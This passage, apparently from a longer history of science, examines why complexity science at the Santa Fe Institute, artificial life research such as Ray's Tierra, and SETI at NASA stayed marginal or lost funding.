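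The founders also welcomed publicity. One of Dillon's interviewees said that a new enterprise needs to create a "fad", and journalists willingly helped. The publisher's description of *Complexity*, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop's popular 1992 book, presents Cowan as setting out at 63 "to start a scientific revolution". Summer schools began in 1988 and had taught more than a thousand students by 2010, but students still had to earn their doctorates elsewhere. The founders gave up the idea of a graduate university in the early 1990s, when it was clear that they could not pay for it.

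### Why complexity scientists have no laboratories

Most complexity institutes own computers and almost no other scientific equipment. Complexity scientists usually say this is because their systems are too complicated to study without them. Li Vigni (2025), in *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent*, disagrees, because ecologists and sociologists studied forests and cities long before anyone could simulate them. He also found in the archives that the Santa Fe Institute's founders had wanted laboratories. One plan from 1984 called for $230 million, including $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms.

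He gives three reasons why the laboratories never appeared. The first was the founders' training as physicists, who tend to look for simple mathematical laws beneath messy appearances. The second was a shortage of money, and the third was a dispute with the neighbours. In 1993 the institute wanted to buy a mansion in the hills above Santa Fe, and residents complained about traffic and new buildings. The city allowed the purchase but banned laboratories from the site. The institute's vice president assured officials that its only experiments were "on whiteboards and computers".

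The dispute probably mattered least of the three. By 1993 the institute had operated without laboratories for nine years and could not have afforded good ones. The shortage of money explains more, including how the field spread, since anyone with some offices and a few computers could set up a similar institute and fill it with visitors.

Physicists with simulations also met resistance from specialists in the subjects they simulated. In 1993, after a workshop on the prehistoric American Southwest, the archaeologist George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann. He worried about the assumption that archaeologists could learn about complexity only from the institute's experts, and asked whether those experts had any interest in his own ideas about it. The institute was expanding in Gieryn's sense, but unlike Tyndall's rivals, who were clergymen, Gumerman was a fellow scientist whose cooperation it needed.

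### A general theory of complex adaptive systems

The institute's largest ambition was a general theory of complex adaptive systems. These are systems, such as economies, ecosystems and immune systems, whose parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings. Gell-Mann summed up the hope as "surface complexity arising out of deep simplicity". If these systems obey the same laws, a discovery about one should help explain the others.

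The physicist Doyne Farmer, closely associated with the institute, thought such laws might show that life and consciousness arise naturally from the way matter organizes itself. But in *The Second Law of Organization* he admitted that nobody had yet made the breakthroughs a broad theory would need. Li Vigni objects on political grounds, arguing in *Hayek at the Santa Fe Institute* that the idea of complex adaptive systems promoted a Darwinian and capitalist view of the economy.

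### The edge of chaos

The best-known proposed general law was that complex computation happens at the "edge of chaos", between order and disorder. Much of the evidence came from cellular automata.

A cellular automaton used here is a row of cells joined at the ends to form a ring. Each cell contains a 0 or a 1, and all the cells change at once according to a fixed rule. If each cell responds to its own value and those of the three nearest cells on each side, there are 2^7 = 128 possible patterns. The rule is then a table with 128 entries, each giving the cell's next value for one pattern. λ is the fraction of entries that are 1s.

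Christopher Langton, who also founded the field of artificial life, sampled many such rules, mostly for two-dimensional grids. When λ was close to 0, the cells usually settled into a fixed pattern. As he increased λ, they began to repeat in cycles, then to form long-lasting structures that were neither regular nor random, and finally to look random. He pointed out that any computation requires a system to store and transmit information. He thought automata near the boundary between order and chaos were most likely to do both. Some researchers went further and suggested that natural selection pushes living things towards the same boundary.

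Norman Packard tested Langton's idea in 1988. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution by keeping the most successful rules in a population and combining and mutating them. The rules had to turn every cell in a ring into a 1 if the ring started with more 1s than 0s, and into a 0 if it started with more 0s. This is difficult because each cell's next state depends on only seven cells. After 100 generations, most of Packard's rules had λ values near 0.25 or 0.80, where he had located the transitions between order and chaos. He concluded that evolution favours the edge of chaos.

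Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, ran a similar experiment 30 times, with about 100 rules in each run. In a shorter account, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, they set out the differences between their results and Packard's:

| After 100 generations | Packard, 1988 | Repeat, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| λ values where most rules gathered | About 0.23 and 0.83 | About 0.43 and 0.57 |
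| Rules in the regions Packard considered critical | About 66% | 5 of 3,000 |

They also explained why a good rule for this task should have a λ close to 1/2. The task treats 1s and 0s alike, so a rule that favours either will make mistakes. For example, in a ring of 128 cells where each of the 128 patterns occurs exactly once, half the cells are 1s. If λ is 0.25, then 128 × 0.25 = 32 cells will be 1s at the next step. Changing a single 0 in the original ring to a 1 gives it a majority of 1s, but this can affect only seven cells at the next step, so at most 39 of the 128 will be 1s. If the rule handles the resulting ring correctly, it will turn every cell into a 0, which is the wrong answer for the ring it started with.

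Mutation pushes the rules in the same direction. In a table where a quarter of the entries are 1s, a random change has a 75 percent chance of replacing a 0 with a 1, which raises λ. Packard had mentioned a rule designed by three other scientists that has a λ of exactly 1/2 and does the task better than any rule in either experiment.

Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings and did not know why his results differed. They suspected it was because of such differences as his program regularly adding new random rules and mutating old ones much more often than theirs did. This leaves some doubt about the failed reproduction, but the argument from symmetry does not depend on these settings. They said they had not disproved a link between computation and the edge of chaos. They thought nobody had stated the idea precisely enough to test it, and that a different task might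 need a different λ.

Packard's experiment was the only published one that directly connected λ with the ability to compute. By the time the correction appeared, two popular books, including Waldrop's, already had versions of "the edge of chaos" in their subtitles. But researchers at the Santa Fe Institute were evidently willing to check one another's claims. Mitchell and Hraber worked there, the institute helped pay for their study, and they thanked both Langton and Packard for discussing it with them.

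### Horgan's article and the retreat from a general theory

In the winter of 1994, the Santa Fe Institute's president, Edward Knapp, wrote in its bulletin that the institute's influence was growing and that researchers around the world were taking up its approach. In June 1995, *Scientific American* published Horgan's *From Complexity to Perplexity*, which asked whether a unified theory of complex systems was possible and reported that some of the institute's own researchers had doubts.

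Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute, told Horgan that there had been "tremendous hype". The British biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, made the best-remembered remark when he called the work "basically a fact-free science". He was talking about artificial life, only one of the institute's programs, but people came to apply the phrase to the whole institute. Li Vigni did so in his 2021 article, though his later one gives the context.

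According to Li Vigni, the article had a huge effect. The institute's trustees and scientific advisers removed some people and officially gave up the search for a general theory. Researchers turned to narrower topics that still crossed disciplines, such as animal metabolism, the development of cities and contagion. Ellen Goldberg, a microbiologist who succeeded Knapp as president, told Dillon that many of the accusations were wrong but that she could see why "hand-waving" frustrated journalists. From 1996 the institute gave special consideration to young researchers who planned to do experiments or collect data elsewhere.

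Horgan's article cannot have been the only cause. Two years earlier, Mitchell and colleagues had found serious problems with a central claim, and Knapp had announced his resignation before the article appeared. A university department would probably have survived such an article with little change, because its budget and enrolment do not depend on magazine coverage. The institute lacked that protection and had used favourable publicity to gain supporters, so it had good reason to fear bad publicity.

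### Li Vigni's study and the "scientific platform"

Li Vigni carried out the most detailed study of what became of the field. He conducted 198 interviews with 170 people in Europe and the United States, 115 of them complexity scientists, visited about a dozen laboratories and read the Santa Fe Institute's archives. Most of his interviewees came from that institute or a similar one in Paris.

By one count, based on an approximate list by the physicist Stephen Wolfram, the number of complexity institutes rose from about two in 1980 to more than ten in 1994, forty in 2005 and sixty in 2010. The European Commission supported this growth by spending more than €100 million on the field between 2004 and 2015. Growth stopped after 2010, and some institutes appear to have closed. The count makes the field look larger than it was. It includes centres that adopted the complexity label because it suited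 a mixed group of researchers, and most centres had few permanent staff. Even the Santa Fe Institute had only about 15 full-time scientists in 2001, along with more than 100 visitors a year.

Doctoral programs in complexity remained rare, and only six of the 115 scientists still believed in a separate discipline. Most of the others saw complexity as a way of thinking or a convenient umbrella. Their careers depended on their original disciplines. A physicist who models societies must convince other physicists that the work contains enough physics. A German biophysicist remembered colleagues refusing to put "complexity" in a project's title because the word was "too oversold". But when money was available for complexity science, some applicants falsely claimed to have ideas from it, according to an official in Brussels who had met them.

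To explain why such a field survives, Li Vigni calls it a "scientific platform", a meeting place for researchers from different specialties who share some tools and aims and often hold minority views in their own disciplines. They exchange ideas, find allies and apply for money, then return to their disciplines in a stronger position. One French geographer told him that he did not feel more like a complexity scientist than a geographer. On this view, a vague definition is useful because it lets people cooperate without first agreeing on a theory.

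The idea fits the interviews well, but Li Vigni mostly interviewed people at complexity institutes, so he heard less from those who had tried the field and left. He suggests that the idea also describes cognitive science and his own field, the social study of science and technology, though he has not done comparable fieldwork on either. The idea is also hard to disprove, since almost any loose group of researchers shares some tools and hopes to gain from meeting.

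### Whether complexity science failed

Li Vigni concludes that the Santa Fe Institute's founders failed to establish a discipline. They also failed by their own standards, because in 1984 they wanted forty professorships, their own PhDs and a new general science, and they got none of these. The field fails Hambrick and Chen's test too, because few universities appoint or promote anyone as a complexity scientist.

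The methods did much better. Network science, which studies patterns of connection such as who can infect whom, became popular around 2000, and Li Vigni thinks it was very likely responsible for the boom in new institutes. Some network specialists now hold leading positions in physics and computer science. It isn't clear how much credit the Santa Fe Institute deserves. By Li Vigni's account, nearly all the tools complexity scientists share were invented elsewhere before the institute existed, although its researchers developed them and applied them to new subjects. A network scientist who can get a job in a physics department has little need for a department of complexity.

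Even complexity researchers disagree about their field's history. The institute recently asked leading researchers to comment on the field's "foundational" papers. In *Salon des refuses foundational papers of complexity* (2024), the network scientist Petter Holme objected that many of the chosen papers did not lead to today's complexity science, and that some belonged to quite different lines of research. Physicists and biologists argue about their founders too, but their students learn the same basic material from standard textbooks, and students of complexity mostly do not.

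The institute has lasted for four decades, and its annual budget had reached about $12 million by 2020. That is far less than the founders wanted, but a fad would probably not have stayed funded for so long. The institute's survival is better evidence that donors and visiting scholars value it than that universities accept the field. Existing disciplines took over complexity science's most useful methods, while the people who kept the name had few posts to offer, so the field was partly absorbed and partly left marginal.

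In the 2000s a small group of physicists working in computational epidemiology began to use networks and simulations to forecast epidemics. Public health specialists were at first reluctant to treat them as colleagues. According to Li Vigni, some of the physicists gradually won acceptance because their forecasts were successful and they spent time with public health officials.

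## Artificial life

In September 1987 Christopher Langton organized a workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory for people who were trying to reproduce the behaviour of living things in machines. They came from many disciplines, and most had worked on the subject without knowing one another. Langton named their work "artificial life". Steen Rasmussen, a physicist who attended, recalled 36 years later in Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* that the workshop had felt like "coming home". The Santa Fe Institute hosted both artificial life and complexity science, but artificial life had a more definite subject and made a bolder claim about it.

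The research was much older than the name. In the late 1940s the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam worked out on paper how a machine could copy itself, and in the early 1950s Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first programs that imitated evolution. Langton wanted to unite such work behind one aim. *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) recounts how he contrasted biology, the study of life as we know it, with the study of "life as it could be". He hoped for a theoretical biology that would apply to life anywhere, whatever it was made of.

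Biologists could not easily produce such a theory, because all known organisms live on Earth and share a common ancestry. They all use DNA, but nobody can tell from a single case whether life requires DNA or just happened to use it here. Langton's followers proposed to build more cases themselves. Some wrote software, others built robots, and a third group worked with chemicals and cells. They call these branches soft, hard and wet artificial life.

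### The weak claim and the strong claim

People in the field made two claims about what they were building. The weak claim was that simulations help scientists study life, as a computer model of the weather helps meteorologists. The strong claim was that some programs are alive. Langton held the strong view, and told Horgan that if simulated molecules organized themselves into things that ate, reproduced and evolved, he would call those things alive "even if it's in a computer".

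The strong claim was much easier for journalists to explain to their readers than a better model of how ants find food. *Perpetual Novelty*, Whole Earth Review's report on an early conference, argued that people had to study artificial life because it was coming anyway, and cited computer viruses as evidence. Levy's book *Artificial Life* (1992) described the field for general readers only five years after the workshop.

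The strong claim also gave the field what Hambrick and Chen call differentiation, since no other discipline was trying to create new kinds of life. The weak claim did not, because a simulation of ants contributes to the study of ants, and entomologists are the natural people to judge it. But the strong claim was much harder to accept. Biologists had to agree that an organism need not have a body, and they had to consider what life is, a question most of them had not needed to address in their work.

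### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware who had spent years studying tropical vines in Costa Rica, made the best-known attempt to support the strong claim. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) said he intended "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as living if it could copy itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new forms without a limit set by the designer. Computer viruses failed his test because they copied themselves but did not evolve.

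When Ray visited Langton's group in October 1989, only Rasmussen fully believed in the plan. Langton, Doyne Farmer and two others warned him that a random change to ordinary computer code almost always breaks the program. Ray therefore designed an imaginary computer, Tierra, whose language could survive mutation. It had only 32 instructions, about as many as the 20 amino acids from which cells build proteins. Its programs also found pieces of code by matching patterns. To find a section marked 1100, for example, a program gave the opposite pattern, 0011, and the computer searched nearby memory for the closest match. Ray took this idea from the way molecules with complementary shapes fit together.

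He then wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions, the "ancestor", and put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor measured its own length, reserved a space of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Each copy received its own share of processor time and did the same. Once memory was about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, usually the oldest and those that made the most errors. The computer also altered about one in every 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions, so between 3 and 8 percent of new 80-instruction programs contained a copying error. Ray had provided copying, variation and competition for space, but had set the programs no goal.

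Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. A single mutation could produce one kind. The ancestor's copying section began with the pattern 1100, and the pattern 1110 marked the end of the whole program. A mutation that changed 1100 to 1110 put an end marker in the middle of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying section. These offspring could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs read and run one another's code, though not write in one another's memory. When the short program searched for a copying section, it found a neighbour's and used that. It had less to copy than its host, so it reproduced faster.

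Further types followed, and several of them depended on the ones before:

| Type of program | How it reproduced | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, 80 instructions | Used its own copying section | Filled the memory |
| Parasite, 45 instructions | Ran a neighbour's copying section | Spread quickly, then declined as hosts became scarce |
| Resistant host, 79 instructions | Used its own copying section | Eliminated the 45-instruction parasite |
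| Hyper-parasite | Used its own copying section, and made parasites that borrowed it copy the hyper-parasite instead | Drove parasites to extinction |
| Social program | Reproduced only among close relatives | Became dependent on its neighbours |
| Cheater | Joined a social group and made its members copy the cheater | Invaded after the parasites had gone |

Ray (1993) recalls in *How I created life in a virtual universe* that he expected to spend years improving the design, but "all hell broke loose" on the first night, 3 January 1990. He later switched off mutation and found that evolution continued, because faulty copying was mixing code from different programs.

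Ray had not written any of the parasites, but he had let programs run each other's code, which this kind of parasitism requires. Tierra therefore shows that parasites can arise from copying errors and competition in one very simple world. It does not show how they arose on Earth, and Ray did not say that it did. He called his programs "independent instances of life" rather than models of it.

A biologist could accept the first result and reject the rest. Ray noted that hosts and parasites in Tierra rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey in nature. Jack Cowan of the Santa Fe Institute complained to Horgan that when researchers see a simulation resemble something in biology, they at once treat it as a good model, although the likeness is usually accidental. He called this the reminiscence syndrome. The likeness in Tierra is not accidental, because cycles can occur wherever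 one population lives off another. But for the same reason, finding them in a computer reveals little about any particular animal.

Tierra had advantages as an experiment. Ray told Messenger, his university's magazine, that he could repeat a run exactly and follow every individual's genetic code, which no field ecologist can do. In a later paper, Ray reported that evolved programs had made their own procedures 5.75 times more efficient within a few hours. That result was more obviously interesting to software engineers than to biologists.

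The strong claim was also doubtful under Ray's own definition. He reported open-ended evolution in 1991, but according to Scientific American the complexity and novelty of programs in Tierra and similar systems eventually level off. If so, the programs copy themselves and evolve, but not in the open-ended way that the second half of his definition requires. Stepney (2025), in *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, concludes that no virtual system yet meets all the requirements for life, although researchers have made significant progress on single mechanisms and perhaps on "partially alive" systems.

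The project also put Ray's career at risk. He was already struggling to get tenure in a biology department when he lost interest in the research he would be judged on. After returning from Langton's group, he handed in his tenure file, gave up rainforest research after 15 years, and only then began to write Tierra. A younger biologist without those years of research would have had little to put in the file.

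### Two outside views of the field

The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich studied artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute during the 1990s and published a book about them, *Silicon Second Nature*, in 1998. *What Was Life?* (Helmreich, 2011) summarizes his findings. The researchers believed that life is a pattern that could exist in any material, and Helmreich thought their training made this easy to believe. The programmer of the popular computer game SimLife told him he had learned to see the same process running on different kinds of hardware. Another programmer expected to find an information-based measure of how alive something is. Helmreich traced this view of life as a pattern to molecular biologists' habit of describing DNA as a code, and further back to a Western tradition of separating form from matter.

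Helmreich also described how a good demonstration could persuade an audience. At a 1994 conference at MIT, Karl Sims showed a video of creatures, built from simple boxes, that had evolved to swim and perform other tasks in a simulated physical world. The audience laughed as some of them struggled and failed. Helmreich found the creatures cute, and he doubted that anyone would have thought them lifelike after seeing the same program as lines of text.

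His evidence explains why the strong claim appealed to people trained in computing, but it does not show that they were wrong. It also suggests why biologists, who handle organisms that dry out, starve and rot, were slower to treat life as separate from the material it is made of.

John Maynard Smith's charge of "fact-free science" is harder to attribute to a difference in training. He had pioneered the use of mathematics in biology, so he was used to abstract models, and he had taken an early interest in the work at Santa Fe. He told Horgan that he was the only person who mentioned a fact during his last visit, and that the others seemed to think mentioning it was in bad taste. Stuart Kauffman, his former student and one of artificial life's founders, partly agreed, saying he sometimes could not tell where research about the world ended and "really neat computer games" began.

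Whether the charge is fair depends on whether the strong claim is true. If Tierra contains living things, Ray's observations of its parasites are biological facts. Otherwise they are facts about software, and somebody still has to compare them with real parasites. Maynard Smith evidently took the second view. Langton responded by suggesting to Horgan that science might become more like poetry, which was unlikely to change Maynard Smith's mind.

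### The 2001 workshop in Prague

By 2001, artificial life researchers were worried about their field's standing. At a European conference on artificial life in Prague that September, four of them held a one-day workshop on how other disciplines saw their work. *The View From Elsewhere* (Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, 2002) collects the eight speakers' contributions. Most of the speakers worked in or near artificial life, so their accounts of what outsiders thought were partly secondhand.

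One of these outsiders was the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who had asked why biology needed a definition of life at all and called the search for one "quaintly old-fashioned". Mark Bedau, also a philosopher, replied that he wanted to explain why living things typically have several features together, such as complex organization and the ability to adapt, not to define a word. He admitted that nobody knew whether a general answer existed. Michael Wheeler offered a more modest defence. He thought simulations were similar to the equations that theoretical biologists already used, but could drop some of the equations' unrealistic assumptions, such as infinite populations. This is a good argument for the weak claim, but it makes artificial life a branch of theoretical biology.

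Anil Seth described a precedent from ecology. Since about 1990 some ecologists had simulated each animal separately instead of using averages for the whole population, hoping to unify ecology. Ten years later one of them, Volker Grimm, reviewed such models and found them hard to build, explain and understand. They also had so many adjustable settings that modellers risked getting whatever result they wanted. Grimm advised his colleagues to make more use of population ecologists' existing concepts. Seth thought artificial life had moved from early idealism to similar worries.

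Jason Noble reported that linguists had ignored artificial life. Researchers in the field had shown that simulated speakers and hearers can evolve a shared set of signals. But linguists assume that words have shared meanings, and they mostly study the grammar of real languages, so introductory courses and textbooks did not mention the work. Noble also blamed his own colleagues, who often knew how to program but knew too little about the subject they were modelling. He made an exception for a group at Edinburgh in which linguists and computer scientists worked together. One of its members, Simon Kirby, argued at the workshop that linguists may need simulations because learning, culture and biological evolution all shape language at once.

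Two speakers compared artificial life with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which flourished in the years after the Second World War:

- **The Ratio Club.** This London dining club met from 1949 to 1953. Its 21 members, including Alan Turing, were mostly young physiologists, engineers and mathematicians, and anyone promoted to professor had to resign. Philip Husbands said that almost none of them wanted to found a discipline. They took ideas back to their own subjects, and many became prominent there.
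- **The American cyberneticists.** They held meetings from 1946 to 1953 and did want a new identity. They treated the brain as a logical machine, but neurophysiologists gave this little support because the evidence did not justify it. Ezequiel Di Paolo said that the movement was short-lived, although artificial intelligence and cognitive science grew out of it.

Husbands warned that some biologists had seen artificial lifers as meddlers with laptops who expected to solve biology's fundamental problems and move on. He and Di Paolo both preferred the London model, in which other disciplines would take over the results. Di Paolo accepted that artificial life might then be "short-lived and badly remembered". In the final discussion, many participants agreed that artificial life was not a unified science with its own problems. Some thought it should develop its techniques and then dissolve into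 biology, neuroscience and other established disciplines. This proposal was unusual, because the scientists Gieryn studied nearly always fought to enlarge or protect their territory.

Others disagreed. Some said the field held together because it kept inventing tools that other disciplines could use. That explains why the field is useful but not why it should be separate, since people can also invent tools within biology or computer science. Another group said the strong claim made the field distinct, because nobody else was trying to create new forms of life. As the published account points out, this argument appeals only to people who already accept the strong claim.

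### Why the field stayed small

Artificial life researchers still have no shared standard of success. Packard's experiment on the edge of chaos could fail because it made a prediction that others could check. The claim that a program is alive is much harder to test when researchers define life differently. They also disagree about whether the field can achieve its main goal, open-ended evolution. Kauffman now believes it cannot, because nobody can list in advance all the uses that evolution may find for a feather or a swim bladder. His argument shows that we cannot predict such evolution, but it does not obviously show that we cannot start it, since parasites evolved in Ray's program without his having predicted them.

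The philosopher Carol Cleland objects that no artificial system can provide the second example of life that Langton wanted. She argues that software and robots rest on guesses about which features of life on Earth are essential. Synthetic cells avoid this problem, but they reuse the biochemistry of life on Earth. She compares making them to rebuilding a car with some plastic parts and calling it an alternative car. Her objection is strong against a universal theory of life, but much weaker against the narrower claim that simulations can show what follows from a given set of rules.

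The field also doesn't fit neatly into any one university department. Di Paolo observed that the overwhelming majority of its practitioners came from computer science, but many of their questions were biological. A computer science department could hire them but might not see why it should pay for research on life. A biology department would probably ask, as Maynard Smith did, where the facts were. There was also little outside demand for artificial life. No accrediting body required courses in it, and no government agency depended on it the way the US Forest Service came to depend on estimates of viable populations.

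Artificial life researchers whose methods worked usually had another field to work in. Genetic algorithms, like the one in Packard's experiment, have their own large conference, and people who evolve robots can publish in robotics. Rodney Brooks, who co-edited the proceedings of the 1994 artificial life conference, was already a well-known roboticist at MIT. In wet artificial life, the branch other scientists respect most, Craig Venter's team put synthetic genomes into bacteria during the 2010s. Venter was a famous geneticist and did not need to call this work artificial life.

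Langton had gathered several lines of research under the name artificial life, and some of them later did better under other names. John Holland had published his main book on genetic algorithms in 1975, 12 years before Langton's workshop, and geneticists had their own reasons to build genomes. Still, the effect on the field was much the same as if other disciplines had simply taken these subjects from it. People who could show clear results had less reason to call their work artificial life, so those who kept the name were more often working on questions that nobody knew how to settle.

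### A small field that lasted

The field did not dissolve, despite the proposals in Prague. It has an international society, annual conferences and a journal, *Artificial Life*. Langton founded the journal in the winter of 1993–94, and it reached its thirtieth volume in 2024. Lana Sinapayen, then a new member of the society's board, called the community "small but stable" in a 2019 introduction for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. In 2025 the Royal Society's long-established biology journal published Stepney's overview of virtual life, so at least some biologists think the subject is worth their colleagues' time.

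Machine learning researchers have also shown renewed interest in artificial life. Sinapayen reported in 2019 that some were looking to it for new ideas, which she attributed partly to the limits of deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks). She also thought she saw the first signs of a collapse in AI funding. Funding grew instead, but the interest continued. In *From Text to Life* (2024), Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, several of whom worked at AI companies or in machine learning groups, explored how artificial life and large language models could help each other. They found that artificial life researchers had so far been fairly reserved about using language models.

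One attraction of artificial life is open-ended evolution. Rasmussen argues that deep learning systems eventually stop learning and that nobody knows how to build one that doesn't. A program that kept inventing would be valuable whether or not anyone called it alive, so machine learning groups can pursue this goal without accepting the strong claim. They could also take over the work, since they have far more money and computing power than artificial life researchers. A student who wants to study open-endedness may find it easier to get a post in machine learning.

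In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) divides AI into a tradition based on explicit computation and a cybernetic one that he associates with artificial life. He credits the cybernetic tradition with making advances in deep learning possible. Sinapayen names Harvey as an influence on the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. But cyberneticists were modelling networks of neurons in the 1940s, so Harvey's history gives artificial life much of the credit only if those cyberneticists count as part of the field.

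Artificial life has so far failed at what Langton set out to do. No one has convincingly created life in a computer, and there is no general theory of living things. The field also remains marginal by the measures used for the other cases, since few universities appoint specialists in it. The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker calls it "preparadigmatic", meaning that its researchers have not yet agreed on basic theories and methods. This was a reasonable defence of the field in 1990 but is less convincing almost forty years after the workshop.

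The field's small size is a separate matter from its failure to reach that goal. Programs such as Tierra are cheap to run, and researchers with posts in other departments can continue for decades without needing anything from biologists. Some of them do not want the field judged by its uses. When people ask Takashi Ikegami of the University of Tokyo about the merit of artificial life, he asks them what the merit of their grandmother is. A field with an unsolved question, low costs and no regular customers will probably stay small unless someone produces a system that even skeptics find hard to dismiss. Sinapayen thinks the biggest event for artificial life would be the discovery of life on another planet. That would provide a second example of life, although astrobiologists would make the discovery.

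## SETI and astrobiology

Artificial life researchers tried to build a second example of life, while other scientists looked for one in space. Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) look for signals or other traces of technology from civilizations beyond Earth. Exobiology is the study of possible life elsewhere, including microbes. Since the late 1990s most scientists have called it astrobiology, which also covers the origin and history of life on Earth. In the United States both fields depended mainly on NASA. By the end of the 1990s astrobiologists had a NASA institute, but SETI researchers had lost their NASA program.

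### Simpson's objection

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison suggested that a civilization could send microwave signals across the galaxy with fairly little power. The historian Stephen Garber describes what followed in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake listened to two nearby stars from an observatory in West Virginia and picked up one promising signal, which came from a secret military radar. The next year he wrote an equation for N, the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect:

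N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars per year | 10 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.5 |
| ne | Habitable planets around each such star | 2 |
| fl | Share of those planets where life begins | 1 |
| fi | Share of living planets where intelligence evolves | 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that send signals | 0.1 |
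| L | Years for which they send them | 10,000 |

These values give N = 10,000, which was also Drake's own estimate. But if intelligence evolves on only one living planet in a million, N falls to 0.01 and there is probably no civilization to detect. Critics pointed out that scientists had hard data on just one of the seven factors. Drake had meant the equation only as a starting point for discussion.

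In *Science*, the paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1964) noted that NASA already had a space biology program and that people were talking of a new science called exobiology. He found this curious because the new science "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (wording from his book of the same year, as quoted by Today in Science History). He also thought it odd that so many of the people discussing a biological subject were not biologists.

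Ernst Mayr, another eminent evolutionary biologist, still made a similar case in a 1996 debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Mayr said that about 50 billion species had lived on Earth and only one had developed technology, so the chance of finding another was practically zero. Sagan answered that no such argument could replace looking. He also rejected the suggestion that biologists knew better, because the search relied on physics and engineering.

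Mayr's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Drake equation uses the fraction of living planets that produce a technological species, not the fraction of species that become technological. If each species has one chance in 50 billion and a planet produces 50 billion species, we should expect about one technological species per planet. But this doesn't help Sagan much either, because we could only be having the argument on a planet that had produced at least one.

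A better answer to Simpson's objection is that a science can begin without a confirmed example of its subject. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand pointed out in 2005 that physicists spent decades looking for black holes before they had compelling evidence, and that others were searching for proton decay and the Higgs boson without knowing whether either existed. However, physicists usually have a theory that predicts roughly what they should see, so a failed search rules something out. Nobody can predict how strong an alien signal should be or how often it would arrive.

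### NASA's search and its cancellation

John Billingham, a medical doctor who had helped design the Apollo spacesuits, began to promote SETI inside NASA in the late 1960s. In 1971 he and Bernard Oliver, formerly head of research at Hewlett-Packard, proposed an array of a thousand radio dishes, each 100 metres across, that would have cost $10 billion. NASA never built it, and for several years the proposal left people with the false impression that SETI could only be done on that scale. NASA began to pay for more modest design studies in 1975.

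Three years later Senator William Proxmire gave the program one of his "Golden Fleece" awards, with which he ridiculed projects he considered a waste of public money. In 1981 he persuaded Congress to remove its funding for the following year. Sagan then went to see him and convinced him that the research had merit, and Proxmire agreed to stop opposing it. Garber's budget figures show the effect of these decisions:

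| Fiscal year | NASA spending on SETI | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $130,000 | Proxmire's award |
| 1981 | $1.9 million | Proxmire's amendment against the next year's funding |
| 1982 | None | Sagan's meeting with Proxmire, and a petition in *Science* |
| 1983 | $1.8 million | Congress restores the program |
| 1990 | $4.2 million | NASA prepares its equipment |
| 1991 | $11.5 million | Construction and testing |
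| 1993 | $12.0 million | First year of observations |

The larger sums attracted new critics. In 1990 Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid at the supermarket for 75 cents. Congress had the program renamed the High Resolution Microwave Survey, and NASA moved it from its life sciences division to its solar system exploration division.

The survey began on 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's arrival in the Americas. NASA planned to spend about $100 million over ten years. A team using the radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico would study about a thousand nearby stars, while another in California scanned the whole sky. Billingham told the audience at the opening that within minutes the new equipment would outdo all previous searches combined.

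The celebration also attracted the attention of Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada. According to KQED, he told NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, at a budget hearing that something in the agency's budget did not "pass the smell test". On 22 September 1993 Bryan proposed a last-minute amendment to end the survey. The Senate agreed, and a conference of both houses left only $1 million to close it down. Bryan said he hoped this was the end of "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". Jill Tarter, the survey's project scientist, reported in *SETI Is Still Alive* (Tarter, 1994) that her colleagues had completed 200 of their 2,600 planned hours at Arecibo.

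### Why scientific endorsement did not protect the survey

SETI had the support of respected scientists. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences called it worthwhile in 1982 and 1991. Seventy prominent scientists, including the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and the chemist Linus Pauling, signed a 1982 petition in *Science* that Sagan organized. The survey was also cheap. Veggeberg, in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, put NASA's total budget at $15 billion shortly before the search began. SETI's share in 1992 was about 0.08 percent by Garber's figure of $12.25 million, or 0.12 percent by the $17.5 million Billingham remembered.

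Garber argues that this small size was one reason for the cancellation. The survey's staff built much of their own equipment, so no large aerospace company had a contract to defend, and few members of Congress had constituents whose jobs depended on the survey. But Congress also cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a multibillion-dollar particle accelerator, at about the same time. A bigger budget would have brought SETI more allies but also made it a more attractive target for people who wanted to reduce the deficit.

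NASA's leaders had little political strength to spare. Earlier in 1993 they had saved the Space Station by one vote in the House of Representatives, and the Hubble Space Telescope was in orbit with a faulty mirror. Goldin supported SETI in public but could not sustain another long fight. Bryan, unlike Proxmire, refused to meet anyone from the program, though Tarter and her colleagues tried for more than a year to arrange a meeting. When his office finally telephoned at short notice, nobody from NASA was available.

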